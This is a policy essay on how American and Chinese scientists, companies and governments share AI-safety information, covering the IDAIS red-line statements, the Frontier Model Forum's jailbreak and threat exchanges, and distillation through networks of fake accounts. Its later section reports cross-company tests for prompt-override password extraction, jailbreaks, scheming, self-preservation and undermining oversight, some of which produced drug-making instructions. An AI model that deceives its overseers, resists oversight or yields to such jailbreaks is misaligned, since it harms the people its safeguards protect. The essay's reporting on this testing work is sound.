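A meeting lasts two to four days. Participants discuss research and possible rules, turn the discussion into a statement, and present it to people in power. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed a text on the first day and presented it on the second to senior Chinese officials and company heads, among them Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In Venice that September, policymakers joined on the second day.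 One of them, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed the statement. Some groundwork happens between meetings. A month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to see Yao and his colleagues, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

The organisers publish each statement in English and Chinese, but the two versions do not always match. In the English text from Ditchley, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades, while in the Chinese text they believe that it will. The English text from London recommends that states "commit to prevention efforts", while the official Chinese translation recommends that they commit to joint efforts. The English version ends with trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, and the Chinese version with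 hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences are probably mistakes, and they do little harm in a document meant for the press, but the difference between "may" and "will" could matter a lot in a warning about a rival's new model.

### From red lines to common enemies

At Ditchley, the scientists mostly wanted governments to monitor AI development in their own countries. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's research centre, CHAI, carries the full text of their statement. Under its proposals, developers would have to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. They would also give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave. Governments would monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent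 audits.

The signatories also wanted "clear red lines", which they did not yet define. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The signatories asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Under these rules, an American lab with a breakthrough would have had to tell the US government something about it. Whether the Chinese government heard anything would have depended on an "international coordination process" that the scientists left for others to design.

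Five months later, in Beijing, they named five red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
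- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The ban on self-improvement comes closest to covering the kind of breakthrough that would alarm a rival, but its wording still permits a lot. A lab could hand most of its research to a model and comply, as long as a person approved the work and helped. Both countries could therefore comply and still make advances that badly surprise each other.

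The Beijing signatories extended registration to training runs as well as finished models, but again each government would see only those within its own borders. They also proposed an international audit to decide whether a country's products could be sold on world markets. But the auditors would check the country's regulations and would have no obvious reason to look at its newest model.

At their Venice meeting, the scientists came closest to asking for notice of an advance. They wanted an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on model registration, disclosure, incident reporting, emergency plans and "tripwires", preset signs of danger that trigger a response. A developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the design was safe. The scientists also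 wanted research into ways to check such claims. They wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) that they hoped these methods would one day let states verify each other's "declarations of significant training runs".

This assumes that states would declare their big training runs, but the signatories did not say who should make a declaration, when, or how large a run would count. From a declaration, a rival would also learn how much computing power a developer is using, but not what the run produces. A clever new algorithm might not even require an unusual run. Still, declarations would help in the case Founders Pledge imagined, where spies see a rival gathering computing power and fear the worst.

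(The Venice text exists in two versions. In the one that Gardels printed, public and private funders should eventually devote to independent safety research a sum equal to a third of AI research and development, while the other has only "a significant fraction". Some of the signatories may have had second thoughts about the number.)

Chinese and Western scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on AI systems that deceive the people who build them. Earlier statements had placed most dangers in the future, but this time the scientists wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) takes this as a sign of greater urgency, but finds that much of the rest of the statement repeated earlier ones. The signatories asked for safety assurances from developers, red lines whose observance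 others could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Verifying that a model stays within a red line would reassure a rival that it does not do certain things, but the rival would still have to guess how capable the model was.

By the London meeting in April 2026, the scientists' main concern had become human attackers, "from terrorist groups to lone individuals". Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces their statement in both languages. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with minimal resources would have some of the hacking abilities that once belonged only to states. They expected biological weapons to follow more slowly. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate a response.

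Many of the London recommendations are things a ministry could begin work on immediately:

- governments and developers should agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and write them into a legal compact
- companies that make synthetic DNA should have to screen orders for dangerous sequences
- developers should give trusted defenders early access to new models, so that they can repair security holes before attackers find them
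- developers of open-weight models should research and adopt ways to filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of training data

The signatories considered delays especially important for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Such delays would burden Chinese companies most, so the Chinese scientists who signed were not just repeating what suited their country's industry.

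The London statement also has the most explicit provision for passing information between rivals. Governments and industry would share indicators of AI-enabled cyber threats, such as the technical traces of an attack, and the signatories called cross-border arrangements "essential". An American company could then warn China that criminals were using a model to probe hospital networks, but it would have no reason to disclose that it had just trained a much better model. The early access would go to "validated defenders", a group unlikely to include a rival government, and each leading country would build its own capacity to test models.

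The scientists have given up some of their boldest requests. The London text does not demand that developers spend a third of their budgets on safety, or call for shutting down every copy of a system that crosses a line. It mentions loss of control mainly as a possible future risk. A common enemy makes agreement easier, since neither Washington nor Beijing has to admit that its own companies are the problem. The scientists' advice is now more practical, but it covers a subject on which the two governments already had the most reason to cooperate.

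### Who signs

IDAIS lists the signatories' jobs for the first four meetings. The table counts signatories at universities and those who work for or run companies that build frontier models. Anyone with both kinds of job is counted only under companies.

| Meeting | Signatories | At universities | Chinese frontier companies | Western frontier companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
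| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 1 | 1 |

Frontier companies account for six of the 106 signatures, and universities for about half. Most of the rest come from people at non-profits and research institutes, and a handful from former officials such as Robinson and Fu Ying, once China's vice foreign minister, who signed three times. Counting differently would change the numbers slightly. The table excludes Dan Hendrycks, who advises Elon Musk's company xAI but runs a non-profit, and staff of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI, two Chinese research institutes that build models but aren't companies. Including the institutes' staff would widen the Chinese developers' lead over the Western ones.

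The Chinese companies also sent more senior people. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, signed in Beijing, as did Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed in Shanghai. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, was the only Western company employee to sign, and he did so twice. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot appears on any of the four lists.

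Zhang Peng could presumably have decided on the spot to tell the others what Zhipu was training. Bowman may have known as much about Anthropic's plans, but a staff member can't usually reveal an unreleased model without permission.

### Meetings with more companies in the room

In January 2024, the Financial Times reported that employees of American AI companies had held unpublicised meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva the year before. A news story about the Beijing dialogue, reposted by Today in the Markets, also mentioned that leading AI companies had "met Chinese AI experts behind closed doors in recent months". The Geneva meetings were private, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone there learned something about a rival's models that they could not have read in a published paper.

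Singapore's government has brought the two sides together more openly. It held a conference in April 2025, two months after a Paris AI summit where the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration. Euronews (2025) described the Singapore meeting as a chance to show that people still agreed on AI safety. Six of the eight planning committee members, including Bengio, Russell and Zhang, had signed or would soon sign an IDAIS statement, but the contributors also included researchers from Google DeepMind and Tsinghua.

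Their paper, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), lists research that its contributors think is worth doing. It divides this research into three parts: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring systems and intervening once they are in use. The first part includes ways to measure whether a system might escape control. The last also includes helping society withstand harm from AI.

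A second conference followed in May 2026, a month after IDAIS met in London. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records participants from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Huawei, Ant Group and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. So rival developers will send people to the same meeting if they can discuss the subject without revealing secrets. An engineer can agree that the world needs better tests for deception without revealing how her own company's model did on existing ones. Because participants are this cautious, a shared list of research questions is unlikely to reveal a breakthrough.

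The Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI and national security are older than any of these. In a June 2026 essay collection, the Tsinghua centre counts fourteen sessions since October 2019. The two institutions published an interim report, and each published three reports on what AI terms mean. Defining terms is slow work, but it addresses the kind of confusion General Shanahan encountered over autonomous weapons. The participants have since moved on to loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks.

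Xiao's essay for the collection comes close to addressing the problem of breakthroughs. She writes that if governments treat every advance as a move in a contest only one side can win, safety cooperation will become politically impossible just when they need it most. She also worries that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a crisis channel with a deliberately narrow purpose. Officials would use it to establish whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly was real, whether it was confined to one place, and whether someone had disguised it. They would quickly exchange a short form giving the time of the event, the sectors affected, how confident they were about who was responsible, and what they were doing to contain it. This would be useful after an accident, but not when a lab had simply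 built a much stronger model, because there would be no anomaly to report.

### Did governments listen?

Chinese leaders now talk about AI in terms similar to the scientists'. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems, which sounds much like the Venice statement. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), for which MIRI, an American research institute, set out to collect encouraging remarks.

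The same collection, however, shows Chinese officials using this language before the dialogues began, so Xi's wording need not have come from the Venice statement. In July 2023, three months before the scientists met at Ditchley, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that countries should "establish effective risk warning and response mechanisms". He also wanted humanity to be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

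Better evidence comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. The framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including hacking, biological weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. In a companion report, researchers tested 18 leading models against these red lines and indicators. Much of this looks like the Beijing and Venice statements put into practice. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, and Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025.

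The order of events complicates this story. In July 2024, according to Concordia AI, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow warning lines as well as red lines. The scientists in Venice did not propose their early-warning thresholds until September, so the laboratory may have influenced the dialogue on that point. Zhou's red lines came after the Beijing statement, but Western companies were already publishing safety frameworks with capability thresholds, and the Venice signatories said they were building on these.

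The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, may have come more from the people in the dialogues than from their joint statements. It appeared in February 2025, five months after the Venice signatories had praised such institutes and asked states to fund them. Its leaders include Yao, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all of whom signed in Venice. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace the association to Chinese experts with strong international connections. Contact with foreigners plausibly helped, but the United States and Britain already had institutes that China could copy, and at least one founder was already concerned about the danger. Months before the first dialogue, Zeng had signed a public call to pause giant AI experiments and another on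 the risk of extinction.

The theme of the London meeting would probably have come up anyway. The Chinese government had already promised to work with others against terrorists and criminals who use AI in the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, July 2024). An action plan released at Shanghai's AI conference a year later called for a global framework for sharing information on threats. Yao, Zeng and Tse also signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which came from a different forum. Brookings lists AI-enabled cyber and biological risks among the shared concerns that Edelman discussed in Geneva. A month after the London meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks. So many people were urging this that the timing, though suggestive, cannot show whom the presidents listened to.

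Qi claims that unofficial talks between the two countries have had real effects on policy, but doesn't name any. The best candidate may be the agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, calls it an important red line. If private experts helped make the agreement possible, they achieved more than IDAIS can show so far, but neither Qi nor Sun explains how they might have helped.

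Opinion in China was also changing more widely. For most of the five years before 2024, outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western fears about extreme risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). That changed considerably within two years. The dialogues may have helped cause the shift, and they certainly benefited from it. Many of the same people also reached similar conclusions outside the dialogues. Hinton, Yao, Russell, Xue and Zhang co-wrote a paper with others, which warned that world leaders had still not woken up to the risks. University of Oxford (2024) publicised it two months after the Beijing meeting.

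### Closeness to the state

Many of the Chinese participants have government ties. Two of the Shanghai signatories work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy and helps set standards. The Tsinghua centre does research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries. It is fair to ask whether such people sign what they believe or what Beijing allows. China's government has supported an international institution for AI since October 2023, so Chinese scientists risk nothing at home by calling for one.

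Some of the other demands are harder to explain that way. Many Chinese and American companies would not welcome independent auditors with access to their staff and records, or a legally required delay before releasing an open-weight model.

The statements are also easy to sign because they aren't binding. Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance signed a call for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but neither company was obliged to do so, or even to publish how much it spends. The scientists meet because they already worry about advanced AI, so their consensus is limited evidence of what China or the United States will accept.

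The organisers think the Chinese scientists' closeness to officials is what makes the channel useful. From the first meeting, the organisers wanted to "inform intergovernmental processes", and a Chinese scientist could help with that only if officials would listen. In Shanghai the participants took their statement to senior officials and company executives. Around the same time, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. The official summaries do not list the risks they discussed, but few foreign academics get to raise any risk with someone that senior.

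The organisers describe nothing similar on the American side in their accounts of the first four meetings, and they mention no serving American official. The policymakers they name in Venice include Robinson, who left the Irish presidency in 1997. A Western scientist with urgent news would therefore have a fairly short route to Beijing through these dialogues, shorter than a Chinese scientist's route to Washington. But the Western scientist could pass on news of an American breakthrough only if they knew about it, and Bowman was the only signatory at the four meetings who worked for a Western frontier company.

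## What do American AI companies tell one another?

American AI companies rarely send anyone to the scientists' dialogues, but they share sensitive safety information with each other. Six of them have agreed to exchange warnings about flaws in their models, attacks on those models, and dangerous new abilities. If one of the six found that its new model could help someone build a weapon, it could tell the other five in confidence. No Chinese company is part of the agreement, and by April 2026 some members were also using it to look for signs that Chinese companies were copying their models.

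### How the agreement works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following May, according to the Forum's *Publications*. The criteria in the Forum's *Membership* require applicants to show that they can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that their safety reviews can delay or stop a release. Applicants must also help fund the Forum for at least three years. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given by the Forum's executive director to a House of Representatives subcommittee in June, lists the same six members. The members include neither Elon Musk's AI business nor any Chinese developer.

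The founders wanted the Forum to help companies share information about AI risks, but members did not sign an agreement until March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year deciding what it should cover. In the meantime, the Forum took the easier step of helping to notify researchers at the other companies about findings that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and OpenAI had published reports on people misusing its models.

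All the members signed, and they may share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that make a model unsafe or insecure, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is responsible and what methods they use
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously

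Sharing is voluntary, so a company that discovers a dangerous ability can also keep quiet about it.

A company that receives information may use it only for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists. Eight of them are defensive or advisory:

- detecting threats
- monitoring for misuse
- strengthening safeguards against known attacks
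- planning for incidents
- testing models for dangers
- fixing security holes in the company's own systems
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies

The ninth comes closest to ordinary model-building because it lets a company use the information in training, as long as the training is for safety. Suppose Google tells OpenAI about a jailbreak that makes models explain how to culture a virus. OpenAI could generate thousands of artificial examples of the jailbreak and train its own model to refuse them, but it could not use the information to make the model better at biology.

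The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree to do. It describes these systems only in general terms, so it is hard to judge how well they would work if a member misused a competitor's secret. The clearest protection comes from the limits on what members share and how they may use it, because a company that joins knows it won't be expected to discuss prices, customers or training methods.

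The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will stop sharing if they fear that doing so will bring penalties or lawsuits, or help their competitors. It therefore wants to keep the exchanges separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government after a serious event. Companies would probably tell each other less if telling a competitor about a near miss also created a duty to report it. But the separation is also convenient for the members, since five competitors could hear about a near miss that no regulator knew of.

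### The first year

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the information to prepare guidance and test data on questions that both honest researchers and attackers might ask, in fields such as biology and computer security.

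The Forum says that members shared information of all three kinds, but its examples are flaws and ways of fixing them. It does not describe a company warning the others about a dangerous new ability, and it gives no figures for how often members shared information. Jailbreaks are also the easiest thing to share. The same trick often works on several companies' models, so a company that tells its competitors about one can expect useful tips in return, and it reveals little about how it builds its own models. Telling them about a new ability would reveal how far ahead the company was.

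In February the Forum also said it would try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and had not named any new participants. It also wanted to explore sharing information with governments.

### What a member could say about a breakthrough

Suppose a member tests an unreleased model and finds a capability of concern, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The company could tell the other five what the model did, how the testers found out, and which safeguards stopped it. The others could then run the same test on their own models and tighten their filters if the results were bad. They would also learn that a competitor had a model that was unusually good at chemistry. The agreement forbids them to use that knowledge commercially, but their executives would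 find it hard to ignore when they next set a research budget.

Suppose a member discovers a training method that doubles its models' performance without extra computing power. The agreement doesn't cover the method, because it is not a flaw or an attack and does not in itself harm anyone. The company would want to keep it secret anyway. Yet the discovery would change a rival's view of who was ahead more than the nerve agent result would.

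A much better training method would probably also produce a model that was better at hacking. The company that developed it could warn its competitors about the hacking without explaining the method. Its competitors would then know what to defend against, but could only guess how the company had improved its model and whether more surprises were coming.

The hardest case is a model that can do AI research by itself. The Forum gives "model autonomy" as an example of a capability of concern, so a member could argue that the agreement covers such a model. The member could also argue that the model is just a very good research tool, and because sharing is voluntary, the member would decide for itself.

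Anthropic faced a real decision of this kind in 2026 with Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security holes. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the June hearing, said developers had judged the most advanced of the new models too dangerous to release publicly and had instead shared it with about 50 large companies to help them repair flaws "before our adversaries could". Seth Magaziner, another subcommittee member, praised Anthropic for alerting the government and technology companies about Mythos first. Both remarks are in the transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). So a company with an alarming advance did tell others about it before a general release, in far more detail than a warning through the Forum would require. But if Ogles was right about the purpose, it was to help defenders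 before rivals such as China could catch up.

Meserole told the subcommittee that experts had not been surprised by Mythos, or by ChatGPT and DeepSeek before it. In his written testimony, he cited researchers who forecast in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos later reached 93%. If progress stays this regular, experts in both countries can roughly predict what the other side will build, whether or not anyone tells them. But a forecast based on past scores would not predict a method that suddenly doubled performance.

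### Looking for Chinese copies

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information for detecting adversarial distillation, meaning distillation that breaks the model owner's terms. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Forum had published a brief on adversarial distillation in February.

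Signs of distillation seem to fit the agreement's definition of threats, which includes information about who is misusing a model and how. A distiller needs a large number of answers and may spread its questions over many accounts to avoid attention. If Anthropic noticed thousands of new accounts asking similar questions about programming, it could describe the pattern to OpenAI, which could then search its own records for it. Neither company would have to explain how its models work.

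Meserole told the June hearing that the Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach" under antitrust law even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it at all. Bloomberg's headline had the companies uniting to "combat" copying, but Bloomberg reported only that they were sharing information to detect distillation, which is compatible with Meserole's account. The companies can tell each other what distillation looks like, and each can then decide alone what to do about it.

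Google has already acted alone. Sandra Joyce, who runs its threat intelligence group, told the same hearing that in January the company had taken down IPIDEA, a network that let people disguise where they were connecting from. She said more than 500 threat actors had been using it, for distillation among other purposes. If Google and OpenAI instead agreed to ban the same customers or limit the same kinds of questions, they would be deciding together whom to serve, which is much more likely to trouble an antitrust regulator.

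Meserole had a reason to stress these difficulties, because he was asking for clearer guidance on what companies may discuss. He also spoke only for the Forum, and its members could have talked about countermeasures elsewhere. But he was under oath, and his answer did not flatter his organisation, so it is probably a better guide than the headline.

The companies have both a safety reason and a business reason to stop distillation. Training on another model's answers can transfer that model's abilities without its safeguards, as Meserole pointed out, and if the copy is open-weight, anyone can use it for hacking. The copy also competes for the original's customers. In her Senate testimony, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, supported sharing threat intelligence, partly because it also helps against other kinds of misuse. But Toner (2026) warned that concerns about intellectual property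 must not become an excuse for withholding information about risks from governments and the public.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, two of the Forum's members, OpenAI and Anthropic, went beyond exchanging warnings and ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The models were already public, but each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests.

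OpenAI (2025) first checked whether the Claude models would follow a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, the developer gave the model a secret password, and the user then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models got a perfect score, as did OpenAI's o3. They also did slightly better than o3 when the developer's and the user's instructions conflicted. But they were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

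The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions designed to expose made-up answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up. OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of some other aim. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, while Opus 4 did worse when allowed to reason before answering.

Anthropic looked for models that flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped with misuse or undermined human oversight. It found none seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, and Anthropic's testers obtained detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic also reported that o3 was better aligned than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security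 tests*. That finding is easier to believe than a company's praise for its own product, because Anthropic had little commercial reason to invent it.

OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results as a fair contest. In the test of conflicting instructions, for instance, people had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reused them on Claude. Prompts written to exploit Claude's weaknesses might have worked better. Anthropic's tests gave OpenAI some new ideas because they covered things OpenAI had looked at less, such as whether a model would act as a whistleblower.

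The companies learned almost nothing about each other's next models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before either company published its results, and Anthropic's tests did not include it.

In 2026 the two companies came close to a more formal arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this in September. *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* ("OpenAI and Anthropic are in talks to stress-test each other"), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, summarised the terms. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for weaknesses and dangers. Each would have had access to models the other was already selling, but not to unreleased ones. Both promised not to keep the other's data.

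The promise about data matters because safety testers and distillers both ask a model many questions and record the answers. A company that kept the answers from its safety tests could train on them later.

A deal for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's AI got as far as contracts and then collapsed for unknown reasons, according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, suspects that lawyers worried about liability. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a dangerous flaw and OpenAI released the model anyway, anyone the model harmed could use the warning in court. Musk, who has proposed something similar, said the liability in that situation "would be enormous". Nobody has shown that liability concerns ended the deal, but they do give a company a reason to avoid receiving such warnings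 from a competitor. A Chinese company might worry less about American courts, though it might not want its own government to read the warning.

Since then, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up an organisation tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would reportedly set rules for how companies test new models and report safety incidents, and for certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

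Certified auditors might examine unreleased models, which the abandoned deal would not have let a competitor do. They might therefore know about a breakthrough months before other companies, but would presumably have to keep it secret. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He sounded more confident than Meserole had in June, but common testing standards are easier to defend than a joint plan to shut out Chinese customers.

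### Could a Chinese company join?

The Forum's published membership criteria do not mention nationality. Zhipu AI, which signed the corporate safety pledges in Seoul, could try to argue that it meets the criteria. In practice, the members would find it very hard to admit Zhipu. A collection of jailbreaks is instructions for getting round the safeguards on American models, and the members would be very unlikely to give one to a company they suspected of copying those models. A Chinese engineer also could not easily attend a meeting about which Chinese accounts to watch. Meserole wanted clearer guidance on what export controls allow even American companies to share with one another.

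Chinese companies can still use what the Forum publishes. In autumn 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* set out a system for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied supportive statements. Meta did not, though that alone doesn't mean it has left the Forum. The Forum invited comments from outside experts until 21 December and did not limit the invitation to Americans. If DeepSeek or Alibaba adopted the same scale, engineers in both countries would at least mean the same thing by a severe jailbreak. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks tried to reach similar agreement on other AI terms.

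Even with a shared scale, Chinese companies do not have access to the private warnings. If an American company found that its new model could help someone make a nerve agent, five competitors might hear about it quickly, while DeepSeek would have to wait for a public announcement. DeepSeek's engineers might need the warning just as much, because their next model could have the same ability and they might release it for anyone to download. If a Forum member did warn them, they might reasonably wonder whether it was trying to delay their release, since it would also be using the Forum to look for Chinese copies of its models.

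## How much contact do American and Chinese AI companies have?

American and Chinese AI companies have very little reported direct contact. Their staff sometimes attend the same conferences, a few of the companies have signed the same safety pledge, and a Beijing non-profit carries news between them. For much of 2026, American companies publicly accused Chinese companies of copying their models. Even so, each side knows a lot about the other, because researchers in both countries read each other's papers and several leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models.

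### Visits and conferences

The best-documented recent contact was Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI in October 2026, in which no Chinese developer took part. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, said the discussions covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns, and how countries might jointly slow the development of more powerful systems.

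The Americans seem to have been curious. They asked whether China would slow down if the United States did, and wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. This is Ng's account, which Maxwell relays from Politico. Maxwell quotes nobody from OpenAI on how useful the briefing was.

A go-between can give a one-sided picture. Concordia works on safety, so it naturally knows many Chinese people who worry about it. On 2 December Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He and other Chinese advisers were rejecting calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. An OpenAI engineer who left the October briefing hopeful about a joint slowdown would have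 needed to hear Gao's view too.

Conferences bring the companies closer together. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Huawei all sent people to the Singapore meeting in May 2026. Shanghai's World AI Conference, held every July, also attracts foreign experts to workshops and side events. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* highlighted five speakers from Concordia's safety forum at the 2026 conference, and none of them worked for a frontier company. They were academics, a UN official and the head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

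*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were due at the White House state dinner for Xi in September. That same week, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for channels that governments would build. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of AI incidents, and Amodei asked for a global alert system.

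Maxwell's account of Concordia's tour and Roytburg's account of the summit week mention no private meeting between American and Chinese frontier developers. Reporters could easily have missed such a meeting, as they missed the 2023 Geneva meetings for months.

### The promise made in Seoul

In 2024, Zhipu joined American companies in signing the corporate safety pledges in Seoul, which included a promise to publish a framework for managing severe risks. A rival could learn from such a framework which abilities might make Zhipu hold back a model. By July 2026 the Chinese signatories had not published any, according to the notes to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast that Nathan Labenz recorded after two weeks in the country.

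Labenz calls this a real failure. His best guess is that both companies and officials in China regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. He also points out that Anthropic has since dropped the firm "if-then" commitments from its own safety policy. (Anthropic sponsors the podcast.)

Chinese companies are much more open with their regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Labenz reports that they deal with it weekly and sometimes daily. An American lab that told a Chinese counterpart something in confidence would have to assume the regulator might hear it within days.

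### Accusations of copying

The busiest contact between American and Chinese AI companies, measured in messages, is Chinese labs' use of American models, which the American companies want to stop. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and in 2025 it barred Chinese-controlled customers elsewhere. It cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). Chinese labs get around the ban by buying access from resellers who run networks of false accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' questions with those of other customers to hide them.

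Anthropic also said that accounts it traced to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, apparently to produce worked examples for another model to imitate. The accounts also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, apparently so that the grades could guide another model's training. Anthropic said it identified the labs partly from account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

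Anthropic published its first figures in February 2026 and more in September, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarised. Each figure is a minimum number of exchanges with Claude.

| Company | February report | September report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
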